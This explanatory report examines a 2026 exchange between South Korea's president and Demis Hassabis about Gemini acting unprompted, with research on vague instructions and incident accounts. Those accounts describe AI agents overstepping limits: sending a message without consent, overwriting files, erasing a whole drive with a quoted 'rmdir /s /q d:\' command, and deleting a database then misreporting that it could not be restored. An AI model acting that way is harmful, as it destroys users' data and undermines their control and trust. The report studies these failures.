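# President Lee Jae Myung's question to Demis Hassabis about Gemini acting unprompted

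## What Lee and Hassabis said on 27 April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whether it is a bug when Gemini does things that nobody told it to do. Gemini is the name of both Google's main AI model and the app the public uses to access it. Hassabis answered that such models can stray when people's instructions are imprecise, and that anyone who builds or uses AI has to equip it with safeguards. The two also agreed that the world lacks common rules for AI, and Hassabis urged South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore to work on them together.

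The exchange about Gemini was a small part of a meeting that dealt mostly with science, jobs and investment. The question it raised is hard to answer because an AI system can do something unasked for several different reasons. The request may have left too much open, and the system filled the gap badly. Google may have built or configured the product wrongly. Or training may have given the model a tendency that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and different cases may have different explanations.

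### Lee, Hassabis and Gemini

Lee won the snap presidential election of 2025 after pledging to invest 100 trillion won in AI. The Asia Business Daily's *100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?* reported that people in the industry feared much of the money would be wasted. His government wants South Korea to join the United States and China as one of the world's top three AI powers, and Lee has courted foreign executives to help achieve this. He met Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia in October 2025, and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank in November.

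Koreans know Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Hassabis later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), a Financial News editorial, noted that he led Google's core AI work, including Gemini, by the time of the meeting.

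Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Later in 2026, he and Pichai told its staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over running it and developing Gemini. Hassabis, who told Lee that safeguards are essential, now advises the people who have to build them. According to the same messages, the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users. A fault affecting one user in a million would therefore affect about 950 people a month.

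Gemini is a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The prompt, which is the instructions and other text the model receives before it responds, steers it in each conversation. The user's message is often only part of the prompt, since the company that runs an app can add its own instructions. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as writing answers.

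A bug is a fault that makes software behave differently from what its makers intended. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the faulty lines, and someone can usually find and correct them. Lee's question was better than it may sound, because Gemini's behaviour came largely from training and nobody wrote it line by line, so it is much less obvious what would count as a bug in it or where to look for one.

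Hassabis also used the terms "guardrail" and "AGI". A guardrail is a safeguard that limits what an AI system can do or checks what it is about to do, such as a rule that an app must ask its user before it sends a message. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Hassabis describes as AI with all human cognitive abilities. AGI in this sense does not yet exist, but he expects it soon.

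### The conversation

Hassabis had come to Seoul for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match. The Asia Business Daily's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea...Meets President Lee for AI Cooperation* previewed his public conversation with the Go player Lee Sedol on 29 April, and The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) reported that he gave Lee Sedol a plaque there. The president's office, known as the Blue House or Cheong Wa Dae, had announced President Lee's meeting with Hassabis three days ahead. The agenda reported in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee to Meet "AlphaGo Creator" Google DeepMind CEO on April 27* already included the responsible use of AI.

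The meeting began at 3 p.m. Hassabis brought Wilson White, who runs Google's public policy worldwide, and the head of Google Korea. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, policy chief Kim Yong-beom, the chief of staff and the senior secretary for AI joined President Lee. Kim briefed the press afterwards. Hassabis brought a present, a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had signed.

The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* gives the fullest account of the conversation and quotes both men at length. They started with Go. Lee asked Hassabis whether he knew how famous he was in Korea, where AlphaGo's victory had shocked the whole country, and whether anybody could still beat the program. Hassabis thought it would be extremely difficult. Lee then asked about a person playing with an AI's help, and Hassabis replied that a human and an AI together might have a chance against an AI.

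Lee then told Hassabis that South Korea was putting a great deal of public money into AI, and he wondered whether the technology would only improve human welfare or might become a threat to humanity and peace. "Honestly, we cannot know for sure," he added. Hassabis answered indirectly. He said that AI ought to serve science and medicine, and that this was why he had spent a thirty-year career on it. AlphaGo had shown that a machine could learn a skill by itself, he said, and AlphaFold had applied the approach to the study of disease. He granted that there were also clear risks, but in the published exchange he did not address peace.

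Lee then told Hassabis that he often used Gemini himself but had heard that "sometimes Gemini does things it wasn't instructed to do". He asked whether this was some kind of bug or something else.

Lee presented himself as a regular user of Gemini, but he said he had heard about it acting unprompted and did not claim to have experienced this himself. The newspaper's headline, *"Gemini Sometimes Acts Unprompted"*, omits that distinction and presents hearsay as Lee's own testimony. Lee named no incident, although reports in January 2026 that Gemini had sent text messages unasked would fit his description.

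Hassabis said he was delighted that the president used Gemini. He explained that "if our instructions are not precise", foundation models "can sometimes go in a slightly different direction". He said the most important thing in both using and developing AI was always to include proper safety measures, which he called guardrails. More powerful AI, he said, would bring autonomous agents and eventually AGI, and by then people would need safety measures they could control.

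In the newspaper's account, Hassabis spoke of agents as a future development. But his own company was already using agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as generate text, when Lee asked his question. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, offered Korean scientists the use of AlphaEvolve and described it as a coding agent that runs on Gemini.

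*Google to open AI campus in Korea* (Yi, 2026), a report for The Korea Times, says Lee also told Hassabis that the safe use of AI needs international principles or standards, and that the existing ones fall short. Hassabis agreed and said such norms are hard to establish because competition is increasing among companies and between the United States and China. He thought countries such as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore urgently needed to cooperate on a broader framework and pool their knowledge to develop safety measures.

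The rest of the meeting got more headlines in Korea than the exchange about Gemini. Hassabis predicted AGI within five years, possibly by 2030, and a social upheaval larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution. At a signing ceremony the same day, he said it would have ten times the impact and happen ten times as fast, according to Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026). Lee, who has talked about a basic income for more than twenty years, asked whether it was now needed, and Hassabis agreed that it was. The science ministry and Google DeepMind signed an agreement on joint research, training and the responsible use of AI. Google also promised to open an "AI Campus" for Korean researchers in its Seoul offices during 2026, and to consider sending at least ten of its own researchers.

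### What reporters heard and what Kim relayed

These accounts rest on two kinds of evidence, as a longer report of the meeting in The Asia Business Daily shows. It quotes the small talk, the doubt about peace and the Gemini exchange directly, with no intermediary. It then turns to what Kim told the press "following the meeting", and attributes the AGI forecast, the talk of basic income and the research plans to him. Journalists probably heard the opening of the meeting, in person or through a feed, and depended on Kim for the rest.

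The Yonhap news agency's report, which ran in India as Lokmat Times' *S. Korea's President Lee, Google DeepMind CEO discuss responsible use of AI* (2026), also has Hassabis using the word "guardrails". It quotes him as calling AI "very beneficial for the world if it's used in the right way" and then naming the challenge of keeping AI systems within appropriate "guardrails". The quotation sounds as if he said it in English and may well be the closest thing in print to his actual words, although it doesn't mention Gemini.

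The Diplomacy Journal, a Korean magazine, published a different account of the Gemini exchange. In *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, Lee Sung Jun describes the president joking that Gemini sometimes gives unexpected answers. The article includes neither a question about a bug nor a reply about imprecise instructions. Hassabis thanks the president for using Gemini, then warns of malicious use and of AI that can make decisions independently. He calls for minimum guardrails shared by the international community, from the design of AI systems to the addition of security measures.

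That article reads very much like Kim's briefing without attribution. It lists Lee's earlier guests and boasts about Korea's semiconductors, factories and talent in the magazine's own voice, but The Asia Business Daily attributes nearly identical passages to Kim. If the article did come from his briefing, the "joke" is an aide's summary of a moment that reporters had quoted in full. An aide also has reason to summarise it gently, because it is easier diplomatically for a president to tease a guest about odd answers than to ask whether the guest's product is defective.

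The milder version nonetheless came up again in Korean politics. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how the president cited Gemini in October 2026 in a dispute over who may attend cabinet meetings. The opposition lawmaker Lee Jun-seok mocked him for it and recalled that the president had chided Gemini a few months earlier for its occasional off-the-wall answers, according to the Segye Ilbo article *이준석 “통치 근거로 제미나이 드는 대통령, 대통령을 제미나이로 바꿔라* (김, 2026). Lee Jun-seok may have been relying on Kim's briefing or on coverage of it, so his recollection adds little evidence of what the president said.

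The versions differ in substance as well as tone. An odd answer is text on a screen, which the person reading it can ignore. Lee in particular might remember some of Gemini's odd answers. *Still Yoon Seok-yeol’s Government?”...‘AI’ Google Gemini, is repeating reality recognition error*, in Economist Korea, reports that in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly stated that his predecessor's government was in power and that Lee led the opposition, even after a tester had told it about the election. An unrequested action is something an AI system does that its user neither asked for nor approved, and it can have effects before anyone reads anything, such as when the system sends a message to someone else. On balance, the newspaper's version deserves more trust, because it quotes the speakers instead of summarizing them, and because the question about a bug and the answer about instructions fit together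 as an exchange. But it comes from a single newspaper, so it should be read with some caution.

The reports also disagree about which countries Hassabis wanted to see cooperating. Yi lists Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore, while Lee Sung Jun lists Korea, the United States and Singapore. Yi's version is much more plausible. Hassabis had just named the rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle to international norms, so it would be odd for him to propose starting with one of the two rivals. The Korean names for the United Kingdom and the United States, *Yeongguk* and *Miguk*, are also easy to confuse because they differ only in their first syllable. The Diplomacy Journal's English contains another error, too. It has the president asking whether AI is needed in the AI era, but Kim's own words, in a Korea Herald report that survives as ANKASAM's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss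 AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*, make clear that the president asked about basic income.

The regulatory news service MLex distributed the Korean text of Kim's briefing as an official statement with its article *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026). The English summary at the top of the statement covers norms, jobs, basic income and the research agreement, but not the Gemini remark. The Korean text could well show which countries Kim named, but because a briefing gives an aide's paraphrase, it could not establish what the president said about Gemini. That would require a recording of the opening remarks, and none appears to be public.

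Hassabis (2026) gave his own brief account in a post on X two days later, calling the meeting a "thoughtful exchange about AI safety" and about using AI to advance science. The post confirms the subject of the conversation but not the wording.

### How much the wording can bear

The Asia Business Daily's two reports each exist in two English versions, evidently separate translations of the same Korean text. The versions differ slightly in places where the exact wording matters.

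| Version | End of Lee's question | Hassabis on imprecise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily, short report | "Is that some kind of bug, or is it something else?" | the models "can sometimes go in a slightly different direction" |
| The Asia Business Daily, short report, other translation | "Is that a kind of bug, or is there another explanation?" | "the output can sometimes go in a slightly different direction" |
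| The Asia Business Daily, longer report | "Is that kind of issue a bug?" | the models "can sometimes take a slightly different direction" |
| The Asia Business Daily, longer report, other translation | "is that a kind of bug?" | "the results can take slightly different directions" |

The translations are not careful enough to rely on their exact wording. The head of Google Korea appears in them as Koo Yoonkoo, Koo Yoon, Koo Yoon-gu and Yun Goo. The president's worry about peace also differs between versions. In one, people might use AI to attack humanity, while in The Asia Business Daily's other translation of the longer report, AI itself might turn into an attack on humans. Kim's briefing fits the first version better, since he told reporters that both men saw a risk of people abusing AI in warfare.

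In all four versions, Lee had heard of Gemini doing things without instructions to do them, and he asked whether this was a bug. Hassabis spoke first of imprecise instructions, then of guardrails, then of agents and AGI. Only the short report includes the open ending of Lee's question, "or is it something else?", so the phrase is weak evidence that he was inviting a deeper explanation.

It is also unclear whether Hassabis meant that the model or its output drifts when instructions are loose, because Korean sentences often leave out their subject and an English translator has to supply one. If he meant the output, he was talking about answers that don't match the request, but if he meant the model, his remark could also cover actions. Either way, "slightly different direction" is a mild phrase for what Lee had described. It fits a model that writes a long summary when asked for a short one,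 but not an app that replies to the sender of a letter when asked to summarize it.

The phrase "our instructions" is also ambiguous. Hassabis was speaking to a man who uses the app, so the natural reading is that users should word their requests more exactly. But Google also writes instructions for Gemini, and Hassabis mentioned developing AI as well as using it. On that reading, an imprecise instruction could be Google's own, and the company would be responsible.

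Hassabis did not accept or reject the word "bug" in any of the versions. His remedy does not follow from his diagnosis, because he blamed imprecise instructions but recommended guardrails rather than more precise instructions. Guardrails are supposed to catch a system that strays for any reason, so a company would want them even if every user wrote perfect prompts. He also gave no example of an instruction loose enough to produce the behaviour Lee had heard about, so it is hard to tell how much of that behaviour his explanation covers.

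## The view that the instructions were imprecise

Hassabis's remark about imprecise instructions can explain unprompted actions as well as disappointing answers. Nobody who asks for help lists everything the helper should leave alone. Someone who tells an assistant to sort out a clash in tomorrow's calendar will not think to add that it mustn't email the other people involved. If it emails them, the action seems unprompted to the user, although the request neither asked for it nor ruled it out. On this view, Gemini was following its instructions, and the problem was what they left out.

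This explanation does not require a fault in the code or an aim of the model's own, and researchers can test it. If missing detail is the cause, a system should behave well when a request spells everything out, and worse as details are removed and nothing else changes. Several experiments since 2025 have tested this, and on the whole the results support Hassabis.

### How a model fills a gap

Developers train a language model such as Gemini in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text. They then teach it to follow instructions, using examples of instructions paired with good responses and judgements about which responses people prefer. This second stage is called post-training.

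When a user sends a message, the app combines it with the company's own instructions, the earlier conversation and often a list of tools the model can use. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one and adds it, repeating this until the response is complete. Many newer models write out some reasoning first, which may identify a missing detail, but nothing forces them to list what the user left out. When the prompt leaves a choice open, the probabilities learned in training produce a default, such as a polite tone or a summary of a certain length. Small differences in wording can change which default a model produces, which may be part of the reason Korean politicians on opposite sides of a dispute could each cite Gemini in October 2026, as Yi reported.

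Some of the text an agent generates is commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop: the model proposes a command, the harness (the ordinary software around the model) runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next command until the job is finished. A default about which file to delete can therefore do more harm than a default about tone, because it can destroy somebody's work.

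An instruction is underspecified when it leaves choices for the system to make. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification more narrowly, as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The word "essential" matters because every instruction leaves some things open, most of which make no difference. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only if the request and the available context together fail to single out the actions the user wanted. The same words can therefore be clear on one phone and unclear on another.

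### Six choices in one short request

Suppose a user types "tell Minji I'm late" into an assistant that can read the phone's contacts and use its messaging apps. A friend sitting next to the user could probably do this without having to think about it, but the assistant has to work out at least six things.

| Open choice | What might settle it | Result of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Which Minji | Recent messages, today's calendar | The wrong person learns about the user's plans |
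| Which app | The app the two used last | Minji doesn't see the message in time |
| How late | Location and traffic | Minji waits too long, or leaves |
| Whether to give a reason | Very little | The message contains an invented excuse |
| Casual or polite Korean | Earlier messages to Minji | The user sounds rude, or oddly formal |
| Draft or send | A setting, or a rule written by Google | The message goes out before the user has read it |

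As an illustration, if the assistant guesses each of these six choices correctly 90% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it will get all six right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). To get the whole message right 90% of the time, it would need to be right about 98.3% of the time on each choice.

Nobody measured these figures, and the assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. An assistant that picks the wrong Minji will probably also pick the wrong app and the wrong tone, because it is reading the wrong conversation. Without assuming independence, the chance of a flawless message could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The mistakes also differ in how much they matter. Sending the message without showing a draft makes the other five errors more harmful, because the user cannot catch them before Minji sees them.

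### What happens when researchers remove details

Yang and colleagues measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), and wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements. They checked how often Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, though, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so imprecision often does no harm.

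The models' guesses were most often successful about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and least often about requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather (22.9%). "Don't message anyone unless I ask you to" looks more like the weather warning than the summary, so models may be bad at inferring it.

One of the study's results weakens the case for blaming the user. When a company updated its model, compliance with unstated requirements was almost twice as likely as compliance with stated ones to fall by more than 20%. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. A user could therefore get different behaviour from the same imprecise prompt because the company had changed the model.

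That study dealt with written answers from models that are now old. In 2026, Ji and colleagues tested agents on software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They built 69 tasks and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, making 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across the versions of each task. Some versions named the exact object to change, and others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects.

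When agents acted on an instruction that identified its target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest description of the target, that rate fell to 8.6%, and agents changed something they shouldn't have touched in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Vagueness about the intended action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

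The 67.9% includes prompts that named the target but were vague in other ways, so it is not the success rate for a perfect instruction. The agents also ran with all confirmation steps switched off, which not every product allows. Even so, the experiment is close to a direct test of Hassabis's claim, and the wording had a very large effect.

Ji and colleagues also cite a real case. In 2026, an agent reportedly working on a test-environment task for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. They attribute this partly to an instruction that didn't enforce the limit, though one might equally ask why the agent could reach the live database.

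*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on unrequested actions. The researchers took 48 tasks and removed the goal, the background information or the constraints (the rules about what the agent may do), or made them vague. Five models ran in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs. Without the goal, they finished only 13.8%, a failure the user would notice. Without the constraints, they finished 77.5%, slightly more than with complete instructions, but kept to the intended constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both.

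This is very strong evidence for Hassabis's view. The agents nearly always respected stated limits but broke unstated ones. However, the scoring was harsh, because Huang and colleagues marked agents against rules they had deliberately hidden and supplied tools that made the forbidden actions easy. A careful contractor might avoid some of those actions, such as opening a store of credentials, without being told. Other actions broke rules that no one could have guessed. None of the three studies included Gemini.

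### Who has to supply the precision

Google's published advice puts much of the work on the person writing the prompt. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers who use Gemini, recommends "clear and specific instructions", and its *Design multimodal prompts* advises anyone who wants a particular output to say so in the prompt. According to the checklist in Google's *prompt design strategies* for cloud customers, a prompt is probably unclear if it leaves the writer wondering about the scope, the steps or the implicit assumptions.

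Google also has a guide for Korean office workers, *프롬프트 작성 가이드 101* ("Prompt Writing Guide 101"), which labels the parts of its sample prompts as task, context and format. One sample asks Gemini to draft an email promising a chief marketing officer a one-page plan by a given date and listing four things the plan will contain. "Tell Minji I'm late" falls well short of that standard. The sample also begins with the word "draft", which settles the most important of the six choices. This advice is sensible for a marketing department, but a person running for a train will not write a prompt with a task, context and format.

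Hassabis's answer leaves open whether the user or Google should fill such gaps in the instructions. In the Minji example, only the user knows whether to give a reason, but the phone probably has enough information for the assistant to pick the app. Google is best placed to decide whether the assistant sends messages without showing them to the user first, because it can set one rule for everyone.

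Hassabis's answer doesn't settle Lee's question about a bug either, because he did not say what Google intends Gemini to do with an unclear request. If Gemini is meant to check with the user whenever two contacts fit, then sending a message to the wrong Minji is a bug. If it is meant to make its best guess and send the message, then it worked as designed but guessed badly. The user's wording is the same in both cases, so its imprecision can't determine whether there was a bug.

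A deeper objection is that ordinary users can't foresee the gaps in their instructions. To close them all, a user would have to know which choices the system will face, and those depend on tools and settings the user may never have seen. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, note that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, go further and argue that no one can list every caveat and exception. They illustrate this with a joke from a 1987 book on AI, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

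Adding detail to a prompt can also make models follow it less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the prompt stated nineteen.

People cope with one another's vagueness because a competent listener usually guesses well or asks. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that when an AI system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the system is at fault, not the user. This seems right where a reasonable meaning exists. No sensible reading of "summarize this letter" includes writing back to the sender, and if that request counts as imprecise, every request does. But if the user has two close friends called Minji and could be meeting either, even an excellent guesser will sometimes pick the wrong one, so the system has to ask.

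### Asking before acting

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps agents to ask questions. They created 285 underspecified tasks by deleting details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and let the agents question a simulated user who had the missing details. In one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% of the underspecified versions without questions and 78% with them, so asking recovered more than half of the loss.

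This study included Gemini 3 Pro, which asked the user questions less often than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It asked in 63% of trials on those tasks, 18% on simulated office work and 12% on software repair, compared with 97%, 87% and 81% for GPT-5.2. Both models solved 69% of the repair tasks without questions. When they could ask, GPT-5.2 solved 91% and Gemini 3 Pro only 73%. Later Gemini models may behave differently, but the results, which date from February 2026, suggest that around the time of the meeting in Seoul, Google's model could have obtained some of the missing detail by asking the user.

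Training encourages models to guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 paper, points out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and much less to recognise when they should ask one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask is not enough. In their experiments, models given that instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They instead propose training the skill directly. One reward measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the user replies, so a question is rewarded only if the reply carries useful information. Another depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask.

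How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in another. They suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made tool. The company's choice of tools therefore partly determines how often an agent asks, and users can't change those tools by rewording their instructions.

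Too many questions would defeat the purpose of an assistant. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and a loss of trust as the drawbacks of asking, and they tried to vary these by describing the user differently. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was sitting beside it, ready to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and the questions improved its score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the improvement was 16.7 points. Changing a short note in the agent's instructions therefore more than halved the interruptions, but it also led to some mistakes.

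Clarifying questions help least with missing constraints, the omissions that lead to unrequested actions. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions in reply. The share of tasks completed within the rules would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do. Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer but hardly more often when the stakes were higher. An agent that finds two Minjis in the address book has an obvious reason to ask which one the user meant, but nothing there prompts it to ask whether it should send a message at all.

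## The view that the product is at fault

In January 2026 a smartphone user in South Korea said Gemini had asked before sending a message, then sent it without a yes. The user, whom The Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That* calls A, had been chatting with the app about an imagined illegal entry into China. Gemini wrote a "declaration of illegal entry" for this scenario, then suddenly said it would send the declaration and asked A to confirm. A replied, "Why would you send that?" By A's account, the text went out immediately, in the early hours of the morning, to an acquaintance A wasn't particularly close to.

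A hadn't asked for any message to be sent, so imprecise instructions can't explain why one was. If A's account is accurate, the product did something it shouldn't have been able to do. On this view, unrequested actions are defects that the product's maker has to fix.

### The evidence for the January texts

After A's story spread, other Android users told similar ones. One said that Gemini "went out of control" in the middle of a conversation and tried to call the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that handles complaints about rights violations. Another had asked for advice about a crush and said that Gemini tried to message that person. In both stories Gemini only tried to make contact, so something stopped it, perhaps the confirmation step that failed in A's case.

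Google replied that the user may have selected "Yes" on the screen that asks whether to send a message. It did not say that it had checked A's records, and A's account mentions a reply in words but no tap on a button. The evidence that the product is at fault is also weak. It consists of social media posts, and the later ones came from people who had already heard about the first.

These reports match what Lee told Hassabis three months later more closely than anything else in the Korean press. But no known account of the meeting connects them with his question, not even the coverage in The Asia Business Daily, which had reported the January texts. Lee may have had them in mind, or he may have been repeating what an aide or a friend had told him.

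### How Gemini sends a text

Google's help page *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* describes the normal procedure. Gemini's connection to the phone's texting software is on by default for most users, as long as they have given the Google app permission to use SMS. When the user asks Gemini to message a contact, Gemini identifies the contact and, unless told otherwise, uses the app it last used to message them. The user then has to "follow the on-screen instructions". The page doesn't explain what the instructions are or what counts as agreement, so the "Yes" screen is known mainly from Google's reply to the January reports.

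One of Google's examples shows that a user can send what Gemini has written with a short instruction. The user asks for help with a message congratulating a contact on an anniversary, asks for a haiku instead, then types "Send it to" and the contact's name. "It" means whatever Gemini has just written. In A's conversation, the declaration was already on the screen, and Gemini apparently supplied the only things missing, an instruction to send it and a recipient.

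Gemini's messaging tool was also available in more conversations than some users may have realised. *You're not alone* (Android Authority, 2025) reported that from 7 July 2025 Gemini could use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp even for people who had switched off Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that lets Google use their chats to improve its models. Google said this was good for users because they could now send texts without turning the setting on. It added that they could disconnect the apps at any time, but its email announcing the change didn't explain how. There is a good case for the default, since sending texts is a basic function of an assistant. But it also means that someone making up a story about crossing a border may be doing so in a conversation where Gemini can send real messages.

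What happened between Gemini's question and the sending of the message is unknown. A may have tapped "Yes" by accident, as Google suggested. The app may have accepted an answer in words and misread A's objection as consent. Such a misreading is easier in Korean than in English, because the casual verb form *bonae* can be an order ("send it") or part of a question ("why send it?"). Nobody has shown that this happened, however. A third possibility is that the app sent the message without registering any answer.

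Each possibility calls for a different fix. If the app sent the message without an answer, it has an ordinary software fault that a programmer can find. If it mistook a question for a yes, the error was letting a language model judge whether the user had consented. If A tapped the screen by accident, A did approve the message, so sending it was not strictly an unrequested action, but Gemini still proposed it on its own. A confirmation screen that a startled person can accept while objecting to it is also badly designed. Google's reply shifts the blame to A only if the screen was clear, and the company offered no evidence that it was.

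### Lost files and looping apologies

Three better-documented cases involve Google's tools for programmers and Gemini's written answers. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a coding agent operated by typing commands. He wanted to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent misread the result and carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name instead. The next file then gets the same name and can overwrite the one before it.

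After Gupta's files were lost, the agent wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) confirmed the story with a person who replied from an account matching Gupta's, but Google had not responded by publication. The lost code was experimental. Gupta has since deleted his post, as ITPro noted in *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* are wary of such tools.

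A larger loss occurred in November 2025. A Greek photographer who gave his name as Tassos M was using Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, to make a program that would sort photos into folders by rating. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the agent erased his whole D: drive while trying to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. The command was `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. In Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The path at the end, `d:\`, should have been the cache folder but was the entire drive.

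Tassos had also switched on Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without asking. That removed one confirmation step, and the command itself disabled the other. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that he asked for the cache to be cleared, while The Register's account leaves open whether that was the agent's own idea. Neither account includes a request to erase a drive. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but he had backups of most of them. Google said it took such issues seriously and was investigating.

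Agents' apologies are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates them the same way it generates any other text. According to ITPro and The Register, the coding tool Replit deleted a customer's database in another incident that July, then wrongly reported that it could not be restored. The Antigravity case is more convincing because there is a specific command to examine, and that command would have done exactly what Tassos described.

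The best-known form of the third case involved no files. In August 2025 a user posted a long response in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually the universe. Windows Central counted up to 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure* quotes a post by Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, calling the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug" and adding that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released updates to reduce it while working on a full solution.

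Once the model has written "I am a disgrace" several times, the same sentence becomes its most probable continuation, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Such loops are mostly harmless, but Engadget also describes a June 2025 screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created. Kilpatrick's post didn't address that deletion.

The January texts and these three cases can involve a mistake by the model, a weak confirmation step, a fault in the ordinary software around the model, or more than one of these.

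| Case | Model error | Weak confirmation | Ordinary software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to A's acquaintance | Treated part of a story as a message to send | Likely, whether A tapped "Yes" or only objected | Possible, if the app sent it without any answer |
| Gemini CLI | Carried on after a command had failed | Unknown | Possible, if the tool reported the failure unclearly |
| Antigravity | Named the drive instead of a folder | Yes, because Turbo mode removed the check | No sign of one |
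| Looping apologies | Repeated itself and didn't stop | Not relevant to text on a screen | Google said "bug" but not where it was |

If each case has to go under one heading, the January text belongs under poor confirmation design and the other three under model error. None is clearly a software fault, which is what most people mean by a bug. Better wording in the users' requests would probably have changed little. Gupta's request seems to have been clear enough, and a user who asks to clear a cache shouldn't have to say that the rest of the drive must be kept.

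### What a bug is when nobody wrote the behaviour

If a bug is any fault that makes software depart from its makers' intentions, a behaviour that a model learned in training can be a bug even though nobody wrote it. Kilpatrick, a Google manager, publicly used the word in this sense eight months before Lee asked whether it was a bug when Gemini acted strangely. He was describing a different strange behaviour, which no programmer had written either.

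The definition is too broad. Google doesn't intend Gemini to give wrong answers, so every wrong answer would be a bug, and a bug list that includes every mistake a model might make is no use to an engineer.

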